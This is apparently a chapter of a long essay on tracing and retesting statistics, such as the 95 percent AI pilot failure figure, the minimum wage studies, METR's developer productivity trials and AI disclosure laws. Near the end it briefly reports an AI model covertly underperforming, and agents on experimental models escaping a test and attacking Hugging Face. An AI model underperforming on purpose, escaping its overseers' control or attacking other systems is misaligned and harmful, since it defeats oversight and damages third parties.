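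One was an FBI estimate that counterfeiting costs US businesses $200 billion to $250 billion a year. It came from a 2002 press release, and FBI officials told the auditors that they had no record of the data or method behind it. A 2002 press release from Customs and Border Protection put the losses at $200 billion and 750,000 jobs. An official there said the figures were of uncertain origin and had lost all credibility, and the agency told its staff in 2009 to stop using them. A trade association for car-parts makers attributed the third figure, $3 billion in lost sales, to the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission found no record of it, and nobody there could remember producing it.

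The FBI and the customs agency both gave a figure of $200 billion, but neither could say where its number came from. A reader might reasonably have taken the two figures as independent checks, though they may have had a single origin or none. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) could have added to the confusion by also estimating $200 billion, for 2005, which it later raised to $250 billion. Its estimate was of the value of fake goods in international trade, not the sales that American companies lost.

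The FBI and the Commerce Department told the auditors that they relied on industry statistics. Industry associations don't always disclose how they produce their statistics. If an association's number reaches the public through an agency's press release, readers can't see that it came from an interested party.

Even a loss estimate with a clear origin can depend on one assumption. Customs officers valued one shipment of fake sunglasses at $12,146, or $7.9 million at the maker's suggested retail price, 650 times as much. Estimating losses from the retail price means assuming that everyone who bought a fake pair would otherwise have paid full price for a real one.

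Studies of particular industries still suggested to the auditors that counterfeiting was a "sizeable" problem. But an undated page on a US government website, *Are Counterfeiting and Piracy Serious Problems?*, continues to give the FBI's figure of $200 billion to $250 billion in losses, and credits the FBI and three other bodies with the estimates. The page also lists seizures for fiscal year 2010, which ended five months after the auditors reported, so somebody wrote or updated it after the problem with the figure's origin was known.

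### Where the 95 percent came from

In August 2025, newspapers and business websites reported that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues from NANDA, a project then based at the MIT Media Lab that develops ways for AI agents to work together online. The team interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had announced.

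Their main chart shows how far organisations had got with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and with custom tools for particular tasks. The last column of the table converts the custom-tool percentages into numbers of organisations, assuming the percentages are shares of the 52 organisations.

| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Custom tools | Custom tools, firms out of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
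| Looked into them | 80% | 60% | 31 |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| Succeeded | 40% | 5% | 3 |

The 95 percent includes every organisation that did not succeed with a custom tool, even the 80 percent that never piloted one. Of the 20 percent that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded, which is 5 percent of all organisations.

Strictly, that is a quarter of organisations, not of pilots, and one company may run several pilots. The team asked interviewees how many pilots they had launched and how many were now running at scale, but published no totals. If ten companies ran four pilots each and three of the companies had one success each, 7.5 percent of the pilots would have succeeded. The data in the report therefore neither support nor refute the headline.

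Challapally and colleagues caused much of the confusion. They begin their summary by stating that 95 percent of organisations "are getting zero return", and two sentences later they write that 5 percent of pilots are "extracting millions in value". Neither statement matches the chart. They counted a tool as a success there if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that paid for itself would have counted as a failure if nobody had called its effect marked. Nearly 40 percent of organisations had also deployed general-purpose chatbots, which the team acknowledged made individuals more productive.

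In the appendix, the team defined success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and explained that they measured returns six months after the pilot. Elsewhere they wrote that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use. A large company's project could therefore have been on schedule and still not have counted as a success. The team did warn that six months might be too short.

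Another pair of figures is hard to reconcile with the chart. Tools that companies developed with outside partners reportedly reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, and tools they built themselves about 33 percent. The overall rate should then fall between 33 and 67 percent, but the chart implies 25. The 67 and 33 may instead be each approach's share of the successful tools, since they add up to about 100 and a table in the report labels almost the same numbers "% of Deployments".

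The sample is too small to give a precise estimate. If 5 percent means 3 firms in 52, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 percent. For 3 successes among 10 firms that ran pilots, it runs from about 7 to 65 percent, so the corrected figure of a quarter is even less precise than the original. These intervals also assume a random sample, and the team cautioned that companies willing to discuss their difficulties with AI may differ from the rest.

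### What happened to it in the press

*MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), the Fortune article that spread the claim, described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The 150 may be a garbled version of the original report's 153 survey responses, but nothing in that report corresponds to the 350. Estrada also wrote that in-house tools succeeded "only one-third as often" as purchased ones, which would be 22 percent of the time. The original report gives 33 percent, which is half as often.

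Three days later, Kahn's (2025) *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* gave the same sample sizes and "one-third as often" figure. The report contains neither, so he probably took them from his colleague's article. Journalists had some excuse for copying, because the original was hard to get. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, said the link to the report led to a form that asked for personal details and how the applicant planned to use NANDA's kind of technology.

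Other organisations then repeated the claim, not always accurately. IBM's *Why AI projects fail* kept it as a statement about pilots. *Dodge the collision of lofty AI vision and failed integration*, from the software company SAS, turned it into an estimate by MIT that 95 percent of AI projects "will fail", making it a forecast about every kind of AI. NAFEMS, an association for engineers who use computer simulation, quoted the report's statement about 5 percent of pilots correctly, but added that only 5 percent of tools developed in-house reach full-scale use, when the report gives 33 percent. IBM and SAS both sell products and services to companies that want their AI projects to work, so they benefit from a high failure rate.

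Kahn reported that shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies fell sharply that week. He also attributed the fall to a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that investors in AI start-ups were in a bubble, so nobody can say how much of it the report caused. He added that the consultancy Capgemini had found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production, and that stocks had not fallen in response. That would be a success rate of 12 percent, lower than NANDA's rate of one quarter, although the two studies measured different things.

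The MIT name probably made the claim more persuasive, because many people would have assumed it came from a peer-reviewed study. Kimberly Allen, who runs MIT's media relations, wrote in December 2025 that MIT researchers had taken part in the report but that it was "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work". The report's only named reviewer, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of its four authors.

### The authors' interests and the critics'

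Challapally and colleagues blamed the failures mainly on tools that don't remember or learn from feedback. They recommended AI agents that do both, connected by systems such as NANDA. According to Wiblin, all four work on AI agents in some form, two at MIT, one at Microsoft and one at a start-up, and the report doesn't disclose this as a conflict of interest. They would therefore gain if companies' existing AI tools looked like failures, but not if AI in general did.

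The researchers did label their findings preliminary and listed some of the weaknesses that critics later raised, including a sample that may not represent companies in general and definitions of success that varied between organisations. They also warned that companies that buy their AI tools may differ from those that build them, so buying may not explain the gap in success. Kahn saw no indication that the researchers had skewed the results. He also noted that they had blamed the way companies used AI more than the technology, which investors seemed to miss. Goedecke, a blogger who thought the 95 percent figure less alarming than it looked, credited them with emphasising how many employees found chatbots useful.

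The critics have interests too. 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on the dangers of powerful AI, and its advice would look less urgent if AI were failing in business. Raynovich, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, contrasts the report with his own firm's database of more than 130 AI projects, which he concedes is biased because it collects successes. The blog post *The MIT Nanda "Gen AI Divide" report is misleading* compares the report's 52 organisations with the more than 250 that the writer's own company has worked with.

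None of this affects the critics' main point about the 80 percent that never ran a pilot, which anyone can check against the chart, but it is a reason to examine their other claims more closely. Wiblin, for instance, concludes that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit". But the chart counts organisations, not applications, and a tool could qualify as a success by making people more productive without any profit. Raynovich quotes a more careful critic, Kevin Werbach of the Wharton business school, who couldn't find the basis for the 95 percent and asked the project to release its data or retract the report.

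### A provenance check in seven steps

A provenance check means tracing a figure back to its original source and comparing the claim with what was measured. It rarely needs special training. The steps below start with those most likely to settle the matter quickly, since recalculating a number is pointless if it didn't come from a study.

1. Find the first document. Follow each citation back until one leads to a document that presents data, or that gives the figure without citing anybody. A news article about a study doesn't count, even if its writer interviewed the researchers.
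2. Read what the researchers measured. The definition is often in a note under a chart or in an appendix. The MIT paper on ransomware, for example, counted attacks by gangs that it associated with AI, not attacks that used AI.
3. Recompute the headline from the numbers in the document. If it doesn't come out, try other totals until one does, because the total that works usually reveals what the figure really describes.
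4. Check the sample and the denominator. Turn percentages back into people, firms or crashes, and ask who was in the total and who had no chance of succeeding or failing.
5. List who did the work, who paid for it, and which way each of them would like the number to go. Do the same for any critic whose correction looks convincing.
6. Count independent origins, not citations. Two articles with the same mistake probably have the same source, and two studies from one laboratory may share their data.
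7. Look for corrections, withdrawals and later versions, including on the publisher's own site. An organisation may have dropped a figure that others still credit to it.

All seven steps take an hour or two for the 95 percent claim once the reader has the report, and most of the useful information is in one chart and the note beneath it. A shorter check is often enough. In this case, the note alone shows that "zero return" is wrong.

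### When to stop looking

Some figures can't be traced to any data. It is reasonable to stop when the oldest document gives the number without data or a source, and the organisation credited with it can't explain it. A lack of reply is a weaker reason to stop, since the organisation may have a good answer but no time to send it. How long to keep trying depends on how important the figure is. A number in a speech may be worth ten minutes, but the auditors spent a year on their review because Congress had asked for it in a law.

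At that point, the honest course is to publish the trail itself. For the counterfeiting figure, a writer could say that it appeared in a 2002 FBI press release and that the FBI has no record of how it was calculated. That is more useful than calling the figure "disputed", which suggests that two sides have evidence, or "debunked", which suggests that somebody has shown it to be wrong. Somebody could have written an untraceable number whether or not it was true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely change a reader's estimate.

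The trucking association's shortage estimates and the 95 percent figure can both be traced to their sources. The difficulty with the shortage estimates is that the association withholds its method. Most of the people repeating the 95 percent figure had not read its source.

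## Repeating a measurement from the opposing side

Tracing a figure to its source can show that it came from a real study and that people are quoting it correctly. The study may still be wrong, and the way to find out is to repeat the measurement, preferably with someone involved who would like to find a mistake.

### Four ways to check a study

The easiest check is to rerun the original calculations on the original data. This catches mistakes in arithmetic or software, and shows whether the result depends on one debatable choice, such as which extreme values to drop. It can't catch errors in the data. If restaurant managers guessed how many people they employed, the second calculation uses the same guesses.

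Repeating the study with new data can catch a result that arose by chance or that holds only for the first group of people. But a second team that copies the first team's questionnaire also copies its flaws, and a team that admires the original may stop looking for errors once it gets similar numbers.

In an adversarial replication, someone who doubts a result or has the opposite stake repeats the measurement. Doubters look for weaknesses that the original researchers had no reason to look for, such as an odd choice of sample, but they can also introduce errors that favor their own side. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand which results would support each side. This makes the outcome harder for the losing side to dismiss, though it can't catch a mistake that both sides share.

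### New Jersey's minimum wage

Standard economic theory predicts that employers will hire fewer people when the minimum wage rises. On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept its at $4.25. For *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the increase and again about eight months later.

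If each part-timer counts as half a worker, the average New Jersey restaurant grew from 20.4 workers to 21.0, while the average Pennsylvania restaurant shrank from 23.3 to 21.2. New Jersey gained 2.76 workers per restaurant relative to Pennsylvania, or 13 percent. Most of that gain came from the fall in Pennsylvania. The comparison assumes that New Jersey restaurants would have shrunk by the same amount without the minimum wage increase, so the finding relied heavily on 79 Pennsylvania restaurants. Card and Krueger also compared restaurants within New Jersey. Those that already paid $5 or more shrank about as much as the Pennsylvania ones, while those that had paid the old minimum grew.

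The staff numbers were rough. The interviewer accidentally called 11 restaurants twice, and the two sets of answers differed enough to suggest that about 30 percent of the variation between restaurants was error.

Richard Berman of the Employment Policies Institute, a lobbying group backed by restaurants, then collected payroll records from about 70 restaurants and argued in the Wall Street Journal that economists should discard the survey. The similarly named Economic Policy Institute (1996), a think tank that favours higher minimum wages, pointed out that only two researchers had been able to see his data. Those researchers, David Neumark and William Wascher, later took over the data collection to avoid conflicts of interest.

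Neumark and Wascher, in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, used payroll records, including Berman's, from 230 restaurants. For comparable restaurants, the telephone survey implied a 17.6 percent rise in New Jersey employment relative to Pennsylvania, while the payroll records showed a 4.6 percent fall. Changes in staffing also varied three times as much in the survey as in the payroll records. Payroll records are usually more accurate than managers' answers on the telephone, so the critics seemed to have the better evidence.

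In 2000 Card and Krueger replied in a paper with the same title as their first article, *Minimum Wages and Employment*. They reanalysed the payroll records and added government data. The table shows how much the average restaurant grew in New Jersey compared with Pennsylvania in each set of records. The government figures count people, while the others convert part-time work into full-time jobs.

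| Records | Restaurants | New Jersey's change relative to Pennsylvania, in workers | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and Krueger's survey | 410 | +2.76 | 0.1 to 5.4 |
| Payroll records from Berman's group | 72 | −1.28 | −2.5 to −0.05 |
| Payroll records from Neumark and Wascher | 154 | −0.05 | −1.2 to 1.1 |
| All the payroll records | 235 | −0.85 | −1.8 to 0.1 |
| The same, without one restaurant owner | 209 | +0.37 | −0.7 to 1.5 |
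| Government payroll-tax records | 564 | +0.54 | −1.5 to 2.5 |

All 23 Pennsylvania restaurants in Berman's records belonged to one Burger King franchisee, who had expanded his staff more than the New Jersey owners had. His restaurants accounted for almost all of the negative estimate. In the records Neumark and Wascher gathered themselves, staffing fell by the same amount in both states.

The length of the pay period also mattered. Owners reported hours weekly, every two weeks or monthly, and those reporting every two weeks showed the fastest growth. Card and Krueger suspected that Thanksgiving and a big storm in December 1992, which closed restaurants for days, fell in some pay periods but not others. After they adjusted for pay period, restaurant chain and ownership, the gap of −0.85 shrank to −0.09.

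This could have happened without anyone falsifying data. Berman found some of his restaurants through informal industry contacts, so his sample may have been unrepresentative even if every figure was accurate. The later letters to restaurant owners mentioned a restaurant-backed lobbying group, which may have affected who answered.

The government records came from the forms employers file for unemployment insurance, so neither side chose which restaurants appear in them. Employment at the chains grew 0.9 percentage points faster in New Jersey than in the seven Pennsylvania counties of the original survey, with an interval of about −5 to +7, which only just includes the 4.6 percent fall. Adding seven more Pennsylvania counties gives an interval of −1.5 to +7.9, which excludes the fall.

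A federal increase in October 1996 allowed the same test in reverse. It raised the minimum wage in Pennsylvania to $4.75, while New Jersey's was already higher. Over the next year, fast-food employment grew by 10 percent in the seven Pennsylvania counties and by 2 percent in New Jersey. Other differences between the two economies could have caused the faster growth in Pennsylvania, but it is hard to reconcile with a large loss of jobs from the increase.

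Both sides moved to positions far closer than +17.6 and −4.6 percent. Card and Krueger gave up the 13 percent gain and concluded that the minimum wage increase "probably had no effect" on total fast-food employment in New Jersey, and "possibly had a small positive effect". They also granted that some samples would show slightly weaker growth there. Neumark and Wascher still thought the payroll records gave reasonable grounds for believing that employment had fallen, but after seeing the government data they said they could be more decisive about a weaker claim, that the increase had not raised employment.

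The two teams may have still disagreed partly because they measured different things. Neumark and Wascher mainly counted hours, while Card and Krueger counted workers. In 55 restaurants that reported both, the number of workers rose relative to Pennsylvania and the hours per worker fell. Both teams warned against relying on so few restaurants. They had not agreed in advance which measure would settle the argument.

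Economists continued to disagree about the wider literature. A 2014 analysis of 23 studies found that a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage typically reduced employment by about half a percent. A speaker at the Hoover Institution in 2022 found it natural that studies reach different answers, but puzzling that economists summarise the same studies differently. Interested parties also still had a stake in the research. Neumark and Salas disclosed in a later paper with Wascher that the Employment Policies Institute had supported their work.

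### Whether AI speeds up programmers

Early claims about AI and programming came largely from companies that sell the tools. In a trial published in 2023, researchers from Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and MIT hired 95 freelance programmers to write a basic web server. About half could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so the Copilot group needed 55.8 percent less time. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) calls this a 55.8 percent increase in productivity, but somebody who needs 44 percent of the time gets more than twice as much done per hour.

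Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, objected that a small web server is unlike most programming projects and probably resembles code the AI had seen in training. They work at METR, the outside tester described earlier, and ran a trial with 16 developers of open-source software, which anyone may read and modify. Each developer listed real tasks on a project they already knew, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the developers defined the tasks before the toss, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into several.

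| | Copilot trial (2023) | METR's trial (2025) | METR's follow-up (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 95 freelance programmers | 16 developers with an average of 5 years on their project | 57 open-source developers, 10 of them from the 2025 trial |
| Tasks | One small web server | 246 real tasks of about two hours | More than 800 real tasks |
| Pay for METR's developers | – | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
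| Time with AI | 56% less (21 to 89% less) | 19% more (2 to 39% more) | Returning developers: 18% less (38% less to 9% more). New developers: 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

The developers in METR's 2025 trial predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. On a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have taken 71 minutes and believed they had taken 48. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent. In the Copilot trial, programmers underestimated their gain, guessing about 35 percent. These errors are a reason to be wary of surveys such as the one in O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, in which Anthropic's own engineers reported a 50 percent boost.

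The 2025 trial tested whether the earlier Copilot result held for experts working on code they knew well. It was not a failed replication of the Copilot trial, because almost everything about it was different. A closer replication would have given METR's developers the web server task, or given the freelancers a real project.

Other trials suggest that experience explains some of the gap. In field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, those with Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers accounted for most of the gain, and senior ones who knew their code gained little or nothing. Becker and colleagues doubted studies that count pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for review, because AI can lead programmers to make them smaller. *How much does AI impact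 development speed?* (2024), a trial inside Google, measured time instead and found that AI reduced it by about 21 percent.

METR (2025) worried that readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools were not generally useful. Its trial and the Copilot trial are now out of date, because they tested tools from early 2025 and 2022 respectively, and the agents of late 2026 do a much larger share of the work themselves.

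### Why METR's second trial was harder to read

METR (2026) described its follow-up, which began in August 2025, as an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the keenest users did not take part. Among those who did, 30 to 50 percent said they did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", and estimated that such a task would take him 20 hours without AI.

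Keeping a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and two take one hour each. AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26 percent. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the total falls only from 80 hours to 72, a measured saving of 10 percent.

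The pay cut probably made this worse, as METR acknowledged. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to manual work. METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low, and that AI was likely saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, but the trial can't show how much more time, and both of its confidence intervals include zero effect.

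METR listed several possible fixes, each with a drawback. Short, intensive experiments at higher pay might keep AI enthusiasts in the study. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop people from holding back tasks, but even fewer enthusiasts would sign up. Giving everyone the same task would solve both problems, but it would mean returning to the artificial exercises that METR had criticised.

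Research has also turned to records from ordinary work. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies Microsoft's rollout of two agents, one of them its own. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, describes data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers, whose individual gains lasted into May 2026 while review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. Faros sells software that measures engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about these problems. Its data also lack a randomly chosen group working without AI, so other changes at those companies could have contributed to these results. But they cover bugs and incidents that appear after a task is finished, which a trial that only measures time to completion would miss.

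### Opponents who design the test together

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed adversarial collaboration after finding that published exchanges of criticism and reply rarely changed anyone's mind. Under his proposal, opponents design an experiment together, with a neutral colleague as arbiter, and publish jointly. In 2001 he tried it with Ralph Hertwig, who had criticized his work on errors in reasoning about probability. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter. Kahneman and Hertwig agreed on the experiments but still interpreted some of the results differently.

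A later attempt worked better. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, using data people entered on their phones, found no such limit. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the phone data with Mellers and published the result in 2023. Happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people, at around $100,000. Most happy people answered the 2010 survey's questions the same way, so it could detect differences only among the unhappy. Neither man had a reason to look for this pattern until he had to explain the other's result.

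Beliefs about the distant future are harder to test. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about the danger of AI, and neither group moved far toward the other. The concerned group, all specialists, ended with a median estimate of a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with strong records in prediction contests, ended with a median of 0.12 percent.

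The two groups did make progress on what might change their minds. The institute asked them for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their estimates. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one point, so most of the disagreement would remain even after a test that both sides accepted. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, and the concerned group 40 percent, though this question covered more kinds of harm than the one that produced the 20-point gap. Part of the dispute was therefore about timing and definitions.

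The institute has since checked forecasts from an earlier and larger tournament, held in 2022, against outcomes. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters by more, but this tells us little directly about their forecasts of catastrophe, since someone who misjudged progress in mathematics could still be right about extinction. The institute also now runs a panel that regularly collects experts' forecasts, so more predictions can be checked over time.

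### Rules for a fair repeat

Both sides should agree on the measure and the test before they see any results. If the restaurant economists had agreed in 1992 whether to count workers or hours, they would have had less to argue about in 2000. Both sides should also agree on how large a difference would matter, and collect enough data to detect it. Each side should then write down which result would change its mind, as the forecasters did. Who chooses the sample matters as much as the measure, and the safest source is a list that neither side drew up, such as a tax register.

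The data should be open to people who doubt the result. Card and Krueger posted their survey data online, where critics could analyze it. METR published the data from both of its trials, and an outsider has examined them in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. If publication would spoil a test, as with exam questions for AI models, a third party can keep a sealed set of questions, as for FrontierMath. The sealed set should have far more than FrontierMath's 50 questions. If a model answers a quarter of the questions correctly, a 5-point gap between the open and sealed sets could easily be due to chance unless each set had nearly 600 questions.

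The parties should commit to publishing the results, whatever they are, and announce the study before it starts so that outsiders notice if none appear. METR set a good example in its follow-up by publishing estimates it didn't trust and explaining why.

Evaluators need to be paid, but whoever pays them should have no veto over what they publish. A company could pay a fixed fee in advance, ideally through a third party, and have a few weeks to point out factual errors and trade secrets. The evaluators would decide what to change and say publicly if they had removed anything. These terms would be stricter than those for METR's GPT-5 report, which OpenAI's staff had to approve.

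### What the rules can't fix

Good trials are expensive. The developers in METR's first trial worked roughly 490 hours, which at $150 an hour comes to about $74,000, not counting the researchers' own time. To make the confidence interval half as wide, METR would have needed about four times as many tasks, or nearly $300,000 in fees. A trade association can produce an estimate for far less, so nobody will pay to replicate most figures. It makes sense to save the money for figures that laws or large investments depend on.

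Some measurements require the company's cooperation. Epoch AI could retest o3 only after OpenAI had released a version of it. Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer repeat its published results. Developers could solve much of this problem by keeping old versions available to testers for a few years.

Critics have stakes too, and the minimum wage dispute shows that a critic with better records can still have a worse sample. A critic doesn't need to be neutral to replicate a measurement, but someone must be able to check the critic's work. In this case, the decisive evidence came from government records that neither side had collected, and from Berman's data, which Card and Krueger were able to access.

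AI models also change faster than researchers can test them. METR began its second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in late February 2026. At the pace METR reported this November, the length of task that models can manage more than tripled between those dates. A repeat that takes a year will describe a product that few people still use. Researchers can reduce the delay by fixing the method, the tasks and the people's results in advance, so that they only have to rerun the AI half for each new model. That works for tests in which the model works alone. When people work with the model, their habits change along with it, so researchers have to measure the comparison group again each time, and people may no longer agree to be in it.

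## Disclosure rules, audits and official statistics

Few readers will spend an afternoon tracing a figure, and almost none can repeat a trial that cost $74,000 in fees alone. An institution can check a figure once for everyone, or require its publisher to release the information a sceptic would need to check it. Several such arrangements already exist, and lawmakers are considering others. Each would have caught some of the doubtful figures about automation and missed others.

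### Britain's statistics regulator

British government statisticians follow the Code of Practice for Statistics, which was established under a 2007 law. Under the code, statisticians, not ministers, decide how to measure something and when to publish the results. They announce release dates in advance, publish their methods and explain how uncertain the numbers are. The Office for Statistics Regulation, part of an authority that answers to Parliament, checks that they follow the code.

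Official statistics that fall short of quality standards can lose their quality label. In late 2023, the survey behind Britain's unemployment rate got answers from only about 17 percent of its sample. When the figures returned the next year, statisticians labelled them "official statistics in development". AI Impacts' 2022 survey of AI researchers had the same response rate, but no regulator decides how newspapers label its results.

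The authority also writes public letters about misused figures. In 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, wrote to the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, who had repeated the claim that leaving the European Union would free up £350 million a week. That figure included a rebate that Britain never paid to the EU, and it did not subtract what the EU spent in Britain. Norgrove called the claim "a clear misuse of official statistics". Johnson did not retract it and accused Norgrove of distorting what he had written. A letter carries no penalty, so it works only on people who want to avoid embarrassment. It can be quick, though. During the 2024 election campaign, the regulator took only days to point out that the Conservatives' claim of a £2,000 tax rise per household under Labour was a total over four years.

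The United States has no equivalent of Britain's statistics regulator. Such a regulator might have objected when Tesla compared its crashes involving airbag deployment with government data on crashes in which vehicles were towed. It would have had less to say about the trucking association's driver shortage figure or Challenger's layoff count, because the British code is voluntary for private bodies.

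### Asking an American agency for a correction

The Information Quality Act, two paragraphs that Congress attached to a spending bill in 2000, requires federal agencies to set quality standards for the information they publish and to consider correction requests from people affected by that information. Jim Tozzi, a former budget official who lobbied for industry, helped write it.

Under the Act, the agency itself decides whether it made an error. The Salt Institute, a trade association, and the US Chamber of Commerce demanded the data behind a federal health institute's advice that eating less salt lowers blood pressure. They sued, and in 2006 an appeals court ruled that the Act gives nobody a legal right to the information or to a correction.

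A request would still be a sensible way to challenge the government web page that repeats the FBI's untraceable estimate of $200 billion to $250 billion in counterfeiting losses. It would not have helped against the original figure, which appeared in a press release, because the government's guidelines exempt press releases. The Act doesn't cover Congress either, so nobody could have used it against the Senate staff's forecast of 100 million lost jobs. It applies to private estimates only when an agency adopts them. For example, if the Transportation Department published the trucking association's claim of a shortage as fact, the owner-operators' association could file a request.

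### What conflict-of-interest statements do to readers

Medical journals ask authors to list who paid for a study and what other ties they have. Three experiments suggest that readers don't use this information well.

In a 2012 study, 269 doctors read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigour and funding source. They were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial as when the US government had. This was an overreaction, because they marked down rigorous company trials as well as sloppy ones. In a 2019 study covering more than 3,000 reviews, a medical journal randomly chose which peer reviewers would see authors' disclosures. Reviewers who saw them rated the papers 2.74 out of 5 on average, and the rest gave 2.70, so the disclosures made almost no difference.

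The third experiment is more worrying, because disclosure changed what the interested party said. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret, and about $24 if they had to reveal it. The guessers discounted the biased advice more when they knew about the incentive, but by less than the advisers had added, so their final guesses rose from about $17 to $18.

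Advisers in a laboratory experiment have no reputation to lose, so the effect may be smaller for companies. Disclosure statements also help people who compare many studies. Cochrane's reviewers had to know which trials had drug company money before they could measure its effect. The notice Epoch AI now prints beside FrontierMath serves the same purpose. But a statement of interests in the MIT NANDA report would not have revealed that most of the organizations in its 95 percent had never run a pilot.

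### When a misleading claim breaks the law

American companies must have evidence for the factual claims in their advertising. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. Independent tests had found it 53 percent accurate on general writing, barely better than chance. This requirement is probably the strongest existing check on vendors' figures, but it doesn't cover a trade association's estimate in a policy debate, because that isn't an advertisement.

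California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, adds a duty on AI developers that covers only safety. Companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage it (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable chance that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

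Large developers also have to publish the results of their risk assessments and disclose any role outside evaluators played, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That makes it harder to publish only reassuring results, although developers still choose which assessments to run. Large developers send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, as Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains.

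None of this applies to a score on ARC-AGI-3 or a forecast of lost jobs. OpenAI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed, but it might not have had to report even that. Mayer Brown (2025) lists the incidents that developers must report. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

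A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to stop talking about catastrophic risk altogether. That seems a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, where companies can legally say nothing. The compulsory reports limit the damage, because a large developer that says nothing in them breaks the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53 and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act puts more weight on honesty towards regulators. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models that give it incorrect or misleading information up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €10 billion, that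 is up to €300 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

California's biggest case so far over an AI developer's safety assurances relies on much older laws. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state sued in November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes on its first page, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of such tests.

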